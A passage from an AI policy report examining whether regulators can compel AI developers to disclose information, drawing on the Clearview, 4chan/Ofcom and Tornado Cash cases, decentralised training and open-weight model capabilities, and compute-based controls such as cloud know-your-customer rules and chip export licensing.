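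In February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia reached a similar conclusion to the Upper Tribunal's, upholding the privacy commissioner's finding that Clearview had broken the province's law. Borden Ladner Gervais' *Beyond BC* (2026) explains that collecting residents' personal information is likely to create a sufficient connection with the province, even after a company stops doing business there. The ruling confirms that the province's law covers Clearview, but a court in Vancouver has no direct way to make a company in New York delete data.

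AI developers would have less room to dispute jurisdiction than Clearview did. The AI Act's test is whether a model is on the EU market, and it is much easier to prove that Europeans can access a download page than to prove that behaviour is being monitored. Clearview contested its case in the British tribunals, which kept it in contact with the ICO, but a developer with no business in Europe may prefer not to respond at all.

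### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan, an American internet forum where users post anonymously, did not answer a request for information from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover under the Act. In August 2025 it threatened 4chan with a fine of £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, or £26,000 at most, and it confirmed the fine in October. This is the closest precedent for the AI Office, because 4chan's offence was ignoring a regulator's request for information.

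In March 2026 Ofcom imposed three more fines on 4chan, totalling £520,000. The largest, £450,000, was for the site's lack of age checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*. Another £50,000 was for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 was for not explaining in its terms of service how it protects users from that content. If 4chan did not comply by 2 April, it would owe further penalties totalling £800 a day. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded with a cartoon of a giant hamster, according to City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*.

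The hamster was a joke about service of notice. Byrne told LBC that American lawyers say improperly served papers are worth as much as hamster bedding. Ofcom had sent its notices by email. Mondaq's *dear ofcom your case is legally void* sets out 4chan's argument that the notices had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had not used the treaty under which the two countries help each other with legal matters. A regulator that emails notices to a foreign developer may later have to show that email was a valid way to serve them.

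4chan also sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, together with another forum, Kiwi Farms, claiming that the British demands violated their constitutional rights. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. Curcio (2026) explains in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that Ofcom had foreign sovereign immunity, which protects a state and its agencies from most lawsuits in another country's courts. The judge said the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*.

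Ofcom won the case, but the judge's opinion suggested it was unlikely to collect any money. Since 4chan has no operations abroad, Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, and the judge noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He added that they need not enforce foreign penal judgments, which are meant to punish, even when no constitutional right is at stake. These remarks were not part of the ruling, so they don't bind other courts. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats both remarks as decisive. He also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money".

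4chan is not unusual in refusing to pay. Companies had paid two of the eleven fines under the Act, according to a report of Dawes's evidence reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Ofcom had counted 16 fines against six companies in March, so the two figures must use different methods, perhaps because one counts fines on the same company together. The share paid appears even lower by value. In June, LBC reported that Ofcom had issued almost £5.5 million in fines but could confirm only £55,000 in payments, or 1%.

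An AI developer that ignored a European fine might not have all of 4chan's defences. 4chan relies on its right to free speech, and an American court might be more willing to accept a duty to report facts about a product than a duty to restrict what people can read. A developer could still object that a government was forcing it to speak. The rule about penal judgments might also protect it, even if its free speech argument failed.

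American companies may gain the right to sue some foreign regulators in American courts. The GRANITE Act, a bill before both houses of Congress that Byrne supports, would remove sovereign immunity from what he calls foreign censors. The bill's final wording will determine whether an order to publish a training summary would count as censorship.

4chan differs from a large AI laboratory mainly in its commercial presence. It told the court that it has no presence or infrastructure outside the United States, whereas a large laboratory may have offices, employees and paying customers in Europe. The Commission could collect from such a company without going through an American court. The 4chan case is a better guide to what would happen with a small foreign laboratory that offers its models online and has nothing else in the EU.

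### Tornado Cash

Ofcom had a company to fine, but the US government has acted against software that had no operator. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a set of programs that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, prohibiting Americans from dealing with it.

Users of the software challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The relevant law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. Tornado Cash's core programs ran on a blockchain, and nobody, including the people who wrote them, could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. The court held that the programs were not property because no one could own or control them, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The Treasury lifted the sanctions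 in 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*).

The government had more success against a person. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* summarises the case against Storm, one of the founders. Prosecutors accused him of helping criminals conceal more than $1 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers, and of continuing to run the service after the sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of laundering money and evading sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges.

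Even the conviction was uncertain. Storm asked the judge to overturn it for lack of evidence, and she heard arguments in April 2026 but did not rule. His lawyers argued that maintaining lawful software does not make him responsible for how criminals use it. Prosecutors replied that he had profited from the laundering.

Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that prosecutors justified holding the trial in New York by pointing to investors there and to a cloud service that Tornado Cash used, which had an account at a Manhattan bank. Investors and suppliers like these could also help a regulator identify an AI developer.

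Storm had not hidden his identity, but investigators can sometimes find developers who use pseudonyms. An American appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for operating another mixer, Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the service.

AI regulators should not expect to do this often. Governments use criminal investigators against people they suspect of laundering large sums, and are unlikely to do so over a missing training summary. A regulator with only civil powers may not be able to obtain the same evidence. Prosecution also works only if the government can arrest the defendant. Storm is free on $2 million bail under an American court's supervision, but a developer who stays in an uncooperative country would not be arrested in the first place.

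An open-weight model resembles Tornado Cash in that no one can withdraw the copies that other people hold. But *Van Loon* depended on the meaning of "property" in an American sanctions law, and does not prevent a government from regulating whoever publishes a model. A website that hosts the model can also delete the file, which was not possible for the programs on the blockchain.

### Where each case stalled

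The table compares the cases at each of the five steps. Tornado Cash appears twice because the government pursued both the software and one of its founders.

| Step | AI Office's requests | Clearview AI (UK) | 4chan | Tornado Cash software | Roman Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Done, for the companies it chose | Done | Done | **No one in control** | Done |
| Serve notice | Done, for companies that replied | Done; Clearview contested the fine | By email; 4chan disputes that this was valid | No one to notify | Done |
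| Obtain information | Replies under review in October 2026 | Not the main dispute | **4chan did not answer** | No one to ask | Prosecutors gathered their own evidence |
| Impose a penalty | None by mid-October 2026 | **£7.5 million; jurisdiction on appeal** | £540,000 in total, plus daily penalties | Sanctions, which a court rejected | **Convicted on one charge, which he is contesting** |
| Collect or enforce | Not reached | Not reached | **No payment; American courts unlikely to help** | Sanctions lifted in 2025 | Not reached |

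For a pseudonymous AI developer, the process is likely to stop at the first row of the table. A small foreign laboratory could follow 4chan's example and ignore both the request and the fine. One with more money and a plausible legal argument could contest the regulator's authority, as Clearview did. The replies the AI Office has received so far come from more cooperative developers, and the office has not yet tested its powers on one determined to resist.

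### Penalties that work without payment

Counting unpaid fines may underestimate what regulators achieve. A fine can persuade a company to obey the law even if it never pays, and can shut a company that refuses out of a market. Four of the sites that Ofcom pursued have blocked British users. Other companies have changed their behaviour. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and the site introduced age checks. Even Byrne says that only four of roughly 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's orders refused them, and he represents all four. Some of the others may not have complied either, but open defiance like 4chan's appears to be rare.

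A regulator can also make it harder for a company to reach users. With a court order, Ofcom can require payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. Byrne says 4chan has accepted that it may lose its British users, and that people will get around a block with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. For a company that sells to those users, losing their payments could matter much more than a fine.

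An unpaid fine can cause trouble in other ways. If a company that owes money to the EU opens an office or a bank account there, the authorities could seize its funds. Investors and potential buyers usually ask about outstanding penalties, so a start-up that hopes to raise money or sell itself has a reason to settle. A founder might also avoid travelling to a country that is pursuing her company, although a civil fine does not normally lead to arrest. Criminal charges like Storm's would restrict travel far more. None of this puts much pressure on a hobbyist who has no company, wants no investment and has no plans to visit the country.

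These pressures also suit Ofcom's purpose better than the AI Office's. Ofcom wants to protect people in Britain, and when a site blocks British users, most of them can no longer see the harmful material. The AI Office, as a transparency regulator, wants information. If a developer leaves the European market to avoid disclosing it, the AI Office learns nothing about how the developer trained or tested its model, and Europeans can keep using any open-weight copies already in circulation. Threatening to close the market can make a developer disclose, but closing it removes the developer's main reason to do so.

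## How capable a model can an individual or an informal group produce?

Governments would lose little by failing to reach individuals and informal groups if these could produce only weak models. A developer can get a capable model by training one from scratch or by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Groups that train from scratch over the internet have roughly matched Meta's best open-weight model of 2023. Someone who downloads an open-weight model today starts only months behind the leading companies.

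### Why training usually needs a data centre

Training a model takes many small steps. In each step, chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the model's parameters to predict that text slightly better, and make the change before starting the next batch. Thousands of chips share the training of a large model, and each needs the others' results before it can continue. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips exchange updates several times a second. This is manageable in a data centre, where short cables connect the chips directly.

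Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across many computers. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses the example of V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending one full set of corrections to the model and receiving the combined result would take about eight days. Training V3 required roughly 235,000 such exchanges, so the full run would take about 5,000 years.

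Large companies can train a model across several sites by laying their own fibre-optic cables between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which community members supply the computers and no central body coordinates them. An informal group cannot afford thousands of kilometres of fibre, so it has to use the ordinary internet.

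### How decentralised training copes with slow connections

The most important technique is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for many steps before sharing the total change. In tests with up to 500 steps between exchanges, traffic fell by as much as 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

Participants can also send less data each time by rounding every number to a few digits and sending only the largest changes. Each participant records what it left out and adds it to later messages, so small changes still count eventually.

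These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Memory is another obstacle, because a gaming computer can't hold a full copy of a large model. The company Pluralis Research therefore splits the model between participants. In June 2026 it trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of chips, some of them in gaming machines, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of decentralised training. The model is small by current standards, but contributors to such a run don't need professional equipment.

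Researchers have disagreed about how far these methods can go. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. In a December 2025 review, however, Epoch AI concluded that developers could combine known techniques to train much larger models over the internet, although many of these combinations have not been tested at scale. On this view, finding enough chips is the harder problem.

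### The thousandfold gap

When Epoch AI reviewed the field, the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025, which is roughly 1,000 times more than the largest decentralised run.

Decentralised training was growing faster, however. The compute used in its largest runs had increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years, and a 2,000-fold gap in about five and a half years, the figure Epoch gives. Decentralised training would then catch up with the frontier around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

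Epoch doesn't expect that to happen this decade, because it doubts that decentralised projects can attract enough compute. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, performed 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. A frontier data centre performs about 300 times as many. Idle chips around the world could in theory make up the difference, since the largest data centre holds less than 2% of the world's AI compute. But the owners of those chips would have to agree to lend or rent them out.

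Epoch looked at two earlier projects to estimate how much compute people might contribute. One was Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, the network performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to what OpenAI used for GPT-4. That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of the American states' threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that the figure is only a rough guide, because simulating proteins and training AI are very different tasks.

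Bitcoin attracted far more hardware because its participants earn money. Epoch values the network's machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion. That would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A decentralised project that paid its contributors well might therefore grow much larger than one that relied on volunteers.

From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. But at the growth rate Epoch gives, 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, and the frontier would still be roughly 20 times ahead by then.

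### What one group has already trained

The best-documented large run since Epoch's review produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI organised the training. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is within the range Epoch had already reported, and about 1,000 times less than Grok 4 used.

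The run's main advance was that anyone could join without approval. Each participant needed a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. The server trained the model for 20 minutes, compressed its changes to less than a hundredth of their original size, and spent about 70 seconds exchanging them with the others. Software checked whether each contribution improved the model and rejected those that seemed copied or careless. The system rewarded useful contributions and recorded participation on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

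An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues can't give an exact number because they counted accounts on the blockchain, and an account can change owners. The organisers may therefore not know who supplied some of the compute.

Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including one of everyday reasoning. Decentralised training was thus almost three years behind what a large company had released for free.

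0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. But the training would have used more compute than Covenant-72B's only if it ran on more than about 740 billion tokens. The company began training the model again in March 2026, this time in public, and promised to release the result.

A single person could do much less. Each participant in Covenant-72B processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. At that rate, someone with one of these eight-chip servers would need more than three and a half years to train the model alone. In 100 days, the server could perform just under 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Most hobbyists own far less hardware than this.

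### Why compute alone understates the risk

A developer with 1,000 times less compute than another is not necessarily many years behind it in capability. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. All compute figures in the table below are estimates, and Epoch describes the one for Grok 4 as speculative. The score for INTELLECT-1, a model whose decentralised training was organised by the company Prime Intellect, relies on results that developers reported themselves.

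| Model | Developer | Release | Weights public | Training compute | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, with contributors | 2024 | Yes | 6 × 10²² FLOP | About 98 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | No | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | No | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | Yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same, although Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, appears to have used 86 times less compute. It also beat GPT-4 by a wide margin with less than a third of GPT-4's compute. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and decentralised groups can adopt the methods that others publish.

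Training Kimi K2.5 took only about 12 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B. If decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach that scale in about ten months, or in around a year and a half at a fivefold rate. Matching the compute wouldn't guarantee an equally good model, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, also had skilled researchers and carefully prepared data. Even so, a group could build something quite dangerous long before it caught up with the frontier.

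### Who organises these runs

The best-known decentralised projects come from identifiable companies. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research all publish under their own names. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million for Nous Research. A regulator would know where to send a request, and companies that depend on investors have reasons to answer it.

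Kryś and colleagues found that no project had become fully decentralised, but that some aimed to. In such a project, the participants' computers would coordinate the work among themselves, nobody could stop the run, and nobody would clearly be responsible for it. The researchers worry that this would also weaken oversight based on compute. Covenant-72B let participants join without approval, but a company still designed the model, prepared the data and published the results.

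### Starting from an open-weight model

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. (The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and lets people use it only through a website or a paid connection.) The open-weight models scored about 8 points lower on the Capabilities Index, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

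The lag is longer for some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that these models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on that measure. The lag was about seven months in a test of interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the lag in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare.

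The overall lag may be growing. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) suggested that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and American developers had made it harder to train on their models' output. Both changes could plausibly slow Chinese developers. But the article also cited Epoch's finding about cyber capabilities as though it applied to AI in general, which makes the present gap look wider than it did in Epoch's overall measure in May.

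Even a nine-month lag would leave individuals with very capable models. Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Criminals already use such models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

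### What runs on a home computer

Some models that anyone can download are too large to run at home. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) calls it the largest open-weight model so far. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. An individual who wants to use Kimi K3 therefore has to rent servers or pay a company that runs the model.

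Smaller models fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models as capable as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. This may also be true of larger open-weight models, though probably to a lesser degree.

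Someone with such a computer needs no cloud provider and leaves no record of how she uses the model. She could run a stronger model on rented servers, but the rental company would have her payment details and could see how much compute she used.

### What fine-tuning costs

Covenant AI also fine-tuned its model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. According to Lidin and colleagues, this took 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many as the original training. That is about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of compute, which would take one eight-chip server around two and a half weeks at the speed the participants achieved. At $4 per chip per hour, renting the server would cost about $13,000.

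Hobbyists can spend much less, because they usually want to change a model's style or teach it about one subject. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels, takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same server could do it in six or seven minutes, for a few dollars at the same assumed price. Collecting and checking the text would probably cost more than the compute.

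Many people probably do this, but the published figures do not count them directly. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites data from the model hub Hugging Face showing that users had made more variants of Alibaba's models by March 2026 than of Google's and Meta's combined. Some of those users are companies and universities, and some variants may be little more than compressed copies. Xinhua also reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models, but one person or automated system can download a model many times, so the number of people must be far smaller.

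### Combining the two approaches

Informal groups can also pool their computers to improve an open-weight model. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, for which more than 800 computers helped train Alibaba's QwQ-32B further. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the answers that score well. This method suits slow connections better than training from scratch does, because most of the work is generating the attempts, which computers can do separately.

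Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. The cause may have been decentralised training, or flaws that affect reinforcement learning more generally. The method is still worth watching, because a group that starts with a strong model needs much less compute than a group that trains one from scratch.

For now, building on open-weight models matters far more than decentralised training. It gives individuals much stronger models, costs them less and doesn't require them to organise a group. It also carries fewer legal obligations. Under the European Commission's one-third test, someone modifying Kimi K2.5 would become a provider only after using about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the compute of the entire Covenant-72B run.

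Most of the compute and expertise behind such a model still comes from the company that first trained it. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are well-known, and they hold the information about the original training data and tests. A regulator that obtained that information would know a good deal about every model built on these companies' models, but not what each individual had changed.

### If companies stopped releasing their weights

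Individuals depend on a few companies that could stop releasing their models' weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that almost all the largest and most capable open-weight models in 2026 came from China. Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models, kept those of Muse Spark private. Moonshot imposed stricter licence terms on Kimi K3 than on Kimi K2. Companies also waited longer after announcing a model to release its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

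The Chinese government could stop the country's companies from releasing open-weight models. In October 2026 it proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the draft might also restrict "world-leading" language models. By November, Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights (Ding and Anderson). Xi Jinping had called in July for openness as well as security and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that the government had not decided how to balance them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, took the proposed ban as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, but not that it was doing so.

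Companies seem unlikely to stop releasing open models entirely, because some of them profit from these models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Alibaba and Google use them to attract customers to their cloud services. When American officials hinted in July 2026 at a ban on using Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. Even one company that kept releasing strong models could supply individuals everywhere.

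If every such company did stop, people would keep the copies they already had. They could still fine-tune them, and cheaper hardware would let more people run the larger ones. But a model that was four months behind the frontier when the releases ended would be 16 months behind a year later, unless fine-tuning made up some of the difference. Existing models would still be useful for attacks on old or poorly maintained software, while defenders with newer models would find it easier to protect everything else.

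Decentralised training would then matter more, as Kryś and colleagues point out, because it would be one of the few remaining ways to produce new open-weight models. Companies and volunteers who now have little reason to train from scratch might put more money and compute into it. Regulators would have more time before individuals obtained each new capability, but could no longer download the strongest models and test them without the developer's help.

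## Can control of computing power make developers report?

Training a capable model from scratch takes many advanced chips, which the developer has to buy or rent. The supplier is usually a large company with offices, customers and bank accounts in countries that regulate AI. A government that cannot reach a developer may therefore be able to reach its supplier. It could learn the developer's identity from the supplier and order the supplier to withhold chips until the developer reports.

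### Why regulators look to chips

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons why governments can regulate compute, crediting Sastry and colleagues (2024) among others. Large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of machines and power. Compute is also excludable: a company can refuse to sell or rent a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Finally, officials can count compute in FLOP, so a law can set the exact amount that triggers a duty.

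In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could produce the more advanced chips, and only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States made the most advanced. These factories depend on specialised machines from suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. Rules that bind a handful of firms can therefore affect developers almost everywhere.

Control of compute would help a transparency regulator most in identifying developers and penalizing those that don't report. The regulator could identify developers from suppliers' records, and cutting off their access to chips wouldn't require a foreign court to collect a fine. But a supplier doesn't know what its customer found in safety tests. The regulator still needs the developer to disclose those results, and the threat of losing chips can give it a reason to do so.

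### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. In 2023 American providers had no duty to check who these customers were. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring these checks, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

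Under this scheme, a provider would ask a company for its name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors, and check the answers against government registries. It would also identify anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and record their date of birth and home address. The company would outline what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would watch for use that didn't match.

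The provider would record whom it supplied and whom it turned away. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for instance because they were on a sanctions list, had no clear source of funding, or wanted far more compute than leading models normally need. The government could order the provider to suspend a customer who broke the rules.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud providers to airlines, which keep records of passengers, verify their identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. It proposes that providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the law. A provider could, for example, check that a customer whose training run crossed a legal threshold had reported it. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for a transparency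 regulator, because the provider could deny further access until the customer reports.

A provider can already calculate how much compute a customer has used, because it bills by type of chip and by the hour. It can probably also tell whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. But it can't verify what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

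Egan and Heim draw a warning from banking. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did customers' efforts to avoid it. Compliance has also become expensive, with American financial institutions spending an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a scheme for compute to cost far less, because it would cover few providers and few customers.

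They suggest an initial threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

At that level, the scheme would cover large foreign companies that rented from a participating provider, even if they had no business in the regulating country. The hypothetical foreign laboratory described earlier, which trains a model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to identify itself even if it could safely ignore a fine. A company that trained in its own data centre would not be covered unless the law also applied to in-house compute, as both papers suggest it might.

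Individuals and informal groups, named or pseudonymous, would stay well below the threshold. The volunteers and companies behind Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 44 times as much. If a group with no legal entity did reach the threshold, it could not supply proof of incorporation or a list of directors, so it would probably have to nominate someone to take responsibility or do without the compute.

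### The American attempt

The United States began to introduce such a scheme in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the providers' duties into practice. It covered large models with "potential capabilities" that could help with malicious cyber activity, but set no size threshold. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, criticised the proposal later that year in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, asking how a cloud provider was supposed to know what a model could do before anyone had trained it.

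He nevertheless expected the department to finalise the rule, but it does not appear to have done so. The executive order was revoked in January 2025. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That bill would be largely unnecessary if providers already had a general duty to report.

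Ansari considers the executive order a precedent showing that cloud providers can feasibly report. That seems generous if the rule never took effect, because providers would not have had to collect and submit reports under it. The order does show how quickly a reporting duty can disappear when it rests on a president's decision alone.

### Controls on chip sales and remote access

The United States has had more success in restricting who can buy chips. It introduced the current controls on 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports. In guidance issued in May 2026, it told exporters to keep applying for licences when a buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (Bureau of Industry and Security,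 2026).

These rules are meant to keep chips from rival states, and don't require anyone to publish a training summary. But a licence can carry conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials assess some chip exports to China. It requires the final recipient of the chips to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep prohibited parties from using them remotely. A government could also require the recipient to report on the models it trains. Egan and Heim cite a similar idea from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who suggested selling the most advanced American chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards.

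Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent the same chip in a third country. The bureau closed part of this gap on 16 November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the government considers these countries more likely to divert chips. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* adds that a data centre may need a licence to serve companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country with chips it already has.

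The rule applies when a data centre provides access to more than 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the threshold is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In 100 days, these chips could perform at most 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of GPT-4's training compute.

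A Chinese laboratory training a 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in 100 days would need almost six times that capacity, so the rule would easily cover the data centre it rented from. A similar laboratory in a country not under an arms embargo could rent as much as it liked. A hobbyist or an informal group is unlikely to rent 760 chips, and a group without a legal entity has no headquarters by which to apply the rule.

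Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which in late November 2026 had passed the House but was not yet law, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, also contains provisions on remote access. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach that act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

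A complete ban on access to chips could reduce transparency, because a government can offer chips in exchange for information only if it is willing to allow their sale. If Chinese companies can neither buy nor rent American chips, the United States cannot use chips to persuade them to report, and these companies release most of the strongest open-weight models.

### Keeping track of chips

Chips can change hands after an export licence is granted. A registry could give each advanced chip an identification number and record who holds it from the factory until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari thinks this could be done in the near term, partly because few factories make the chips.

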